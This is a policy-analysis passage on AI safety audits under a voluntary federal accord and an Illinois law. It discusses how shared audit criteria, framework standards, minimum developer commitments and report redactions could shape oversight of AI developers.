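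Better assessors would fill only part of the gap, because they would still lack shared criteria. Desai lists "defined criteria" as only one item among several. Under the accord, as Desai describes it, assessors are to check whether a developer's controls work. Each developer designs its own controls and decides what they are for, so each would largely write its own criteria.

A federal body might eventually set common criteria. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the board published minimum requirements for the companies' controls, assessors could report against them even though the accord is voluntary. Companies could still withdraw if they disliked the results, and unlike in Illinois, they would not be fined for skipping the audit.

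### How Illinois could get better criteria

Illinois could keep its audits without accepting whatever developers write. NYU Stern proposes that the agency in charge, which normally handles emergencies and homeland security, issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. NYU Stern also wants other states to set substantive standards for developers' frameworks.

The second proposal, a standard for frameworks, would do more for the criteria. Guidance on auditing might tell auditors to inspect every release rather than a sample, but they would still have little to check if the framework promised only "appropriate testing". A standard for frameworks could require each commitment to name an action, a person responsible, a deadline and the record that would prove the action was taken. This would stop developers from using vague wording to escape the audit, though it wouldn't settle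 how safe a model must be. Legislators could require it before better benchmarks exist.

Legislators could also reduce the incentive to promise little by setting a few minimum commitments, such as testing the final version of every model and recording who approved its release. A developer could not then avoid a penalty by leaving these commitments out of its framework. Legislators could leave harder questions, such as the highest acceptable score on a test of dangerous capabilities, until there was more agreement.

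Redactions may slow learning from the first audits. The 11 May version would have let state officials request the auditor's report with only the redactions that federal law required. The final Act lets developers redact the report to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, even in the copies officials request. The redacted passages may include explanations of how an auditor interpreted an unclear commitment, which officials would need in order to write better criteria.

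The agency must report to the legislature every year from 1 January 2029 and may recommend changes to the Act. Few audits covering the whole of 2028 are likely to be complete by then, so its first recommendations based on audits would probably reach legislators in January 2030, unless it draws on shorter audits or developers' trial runs.
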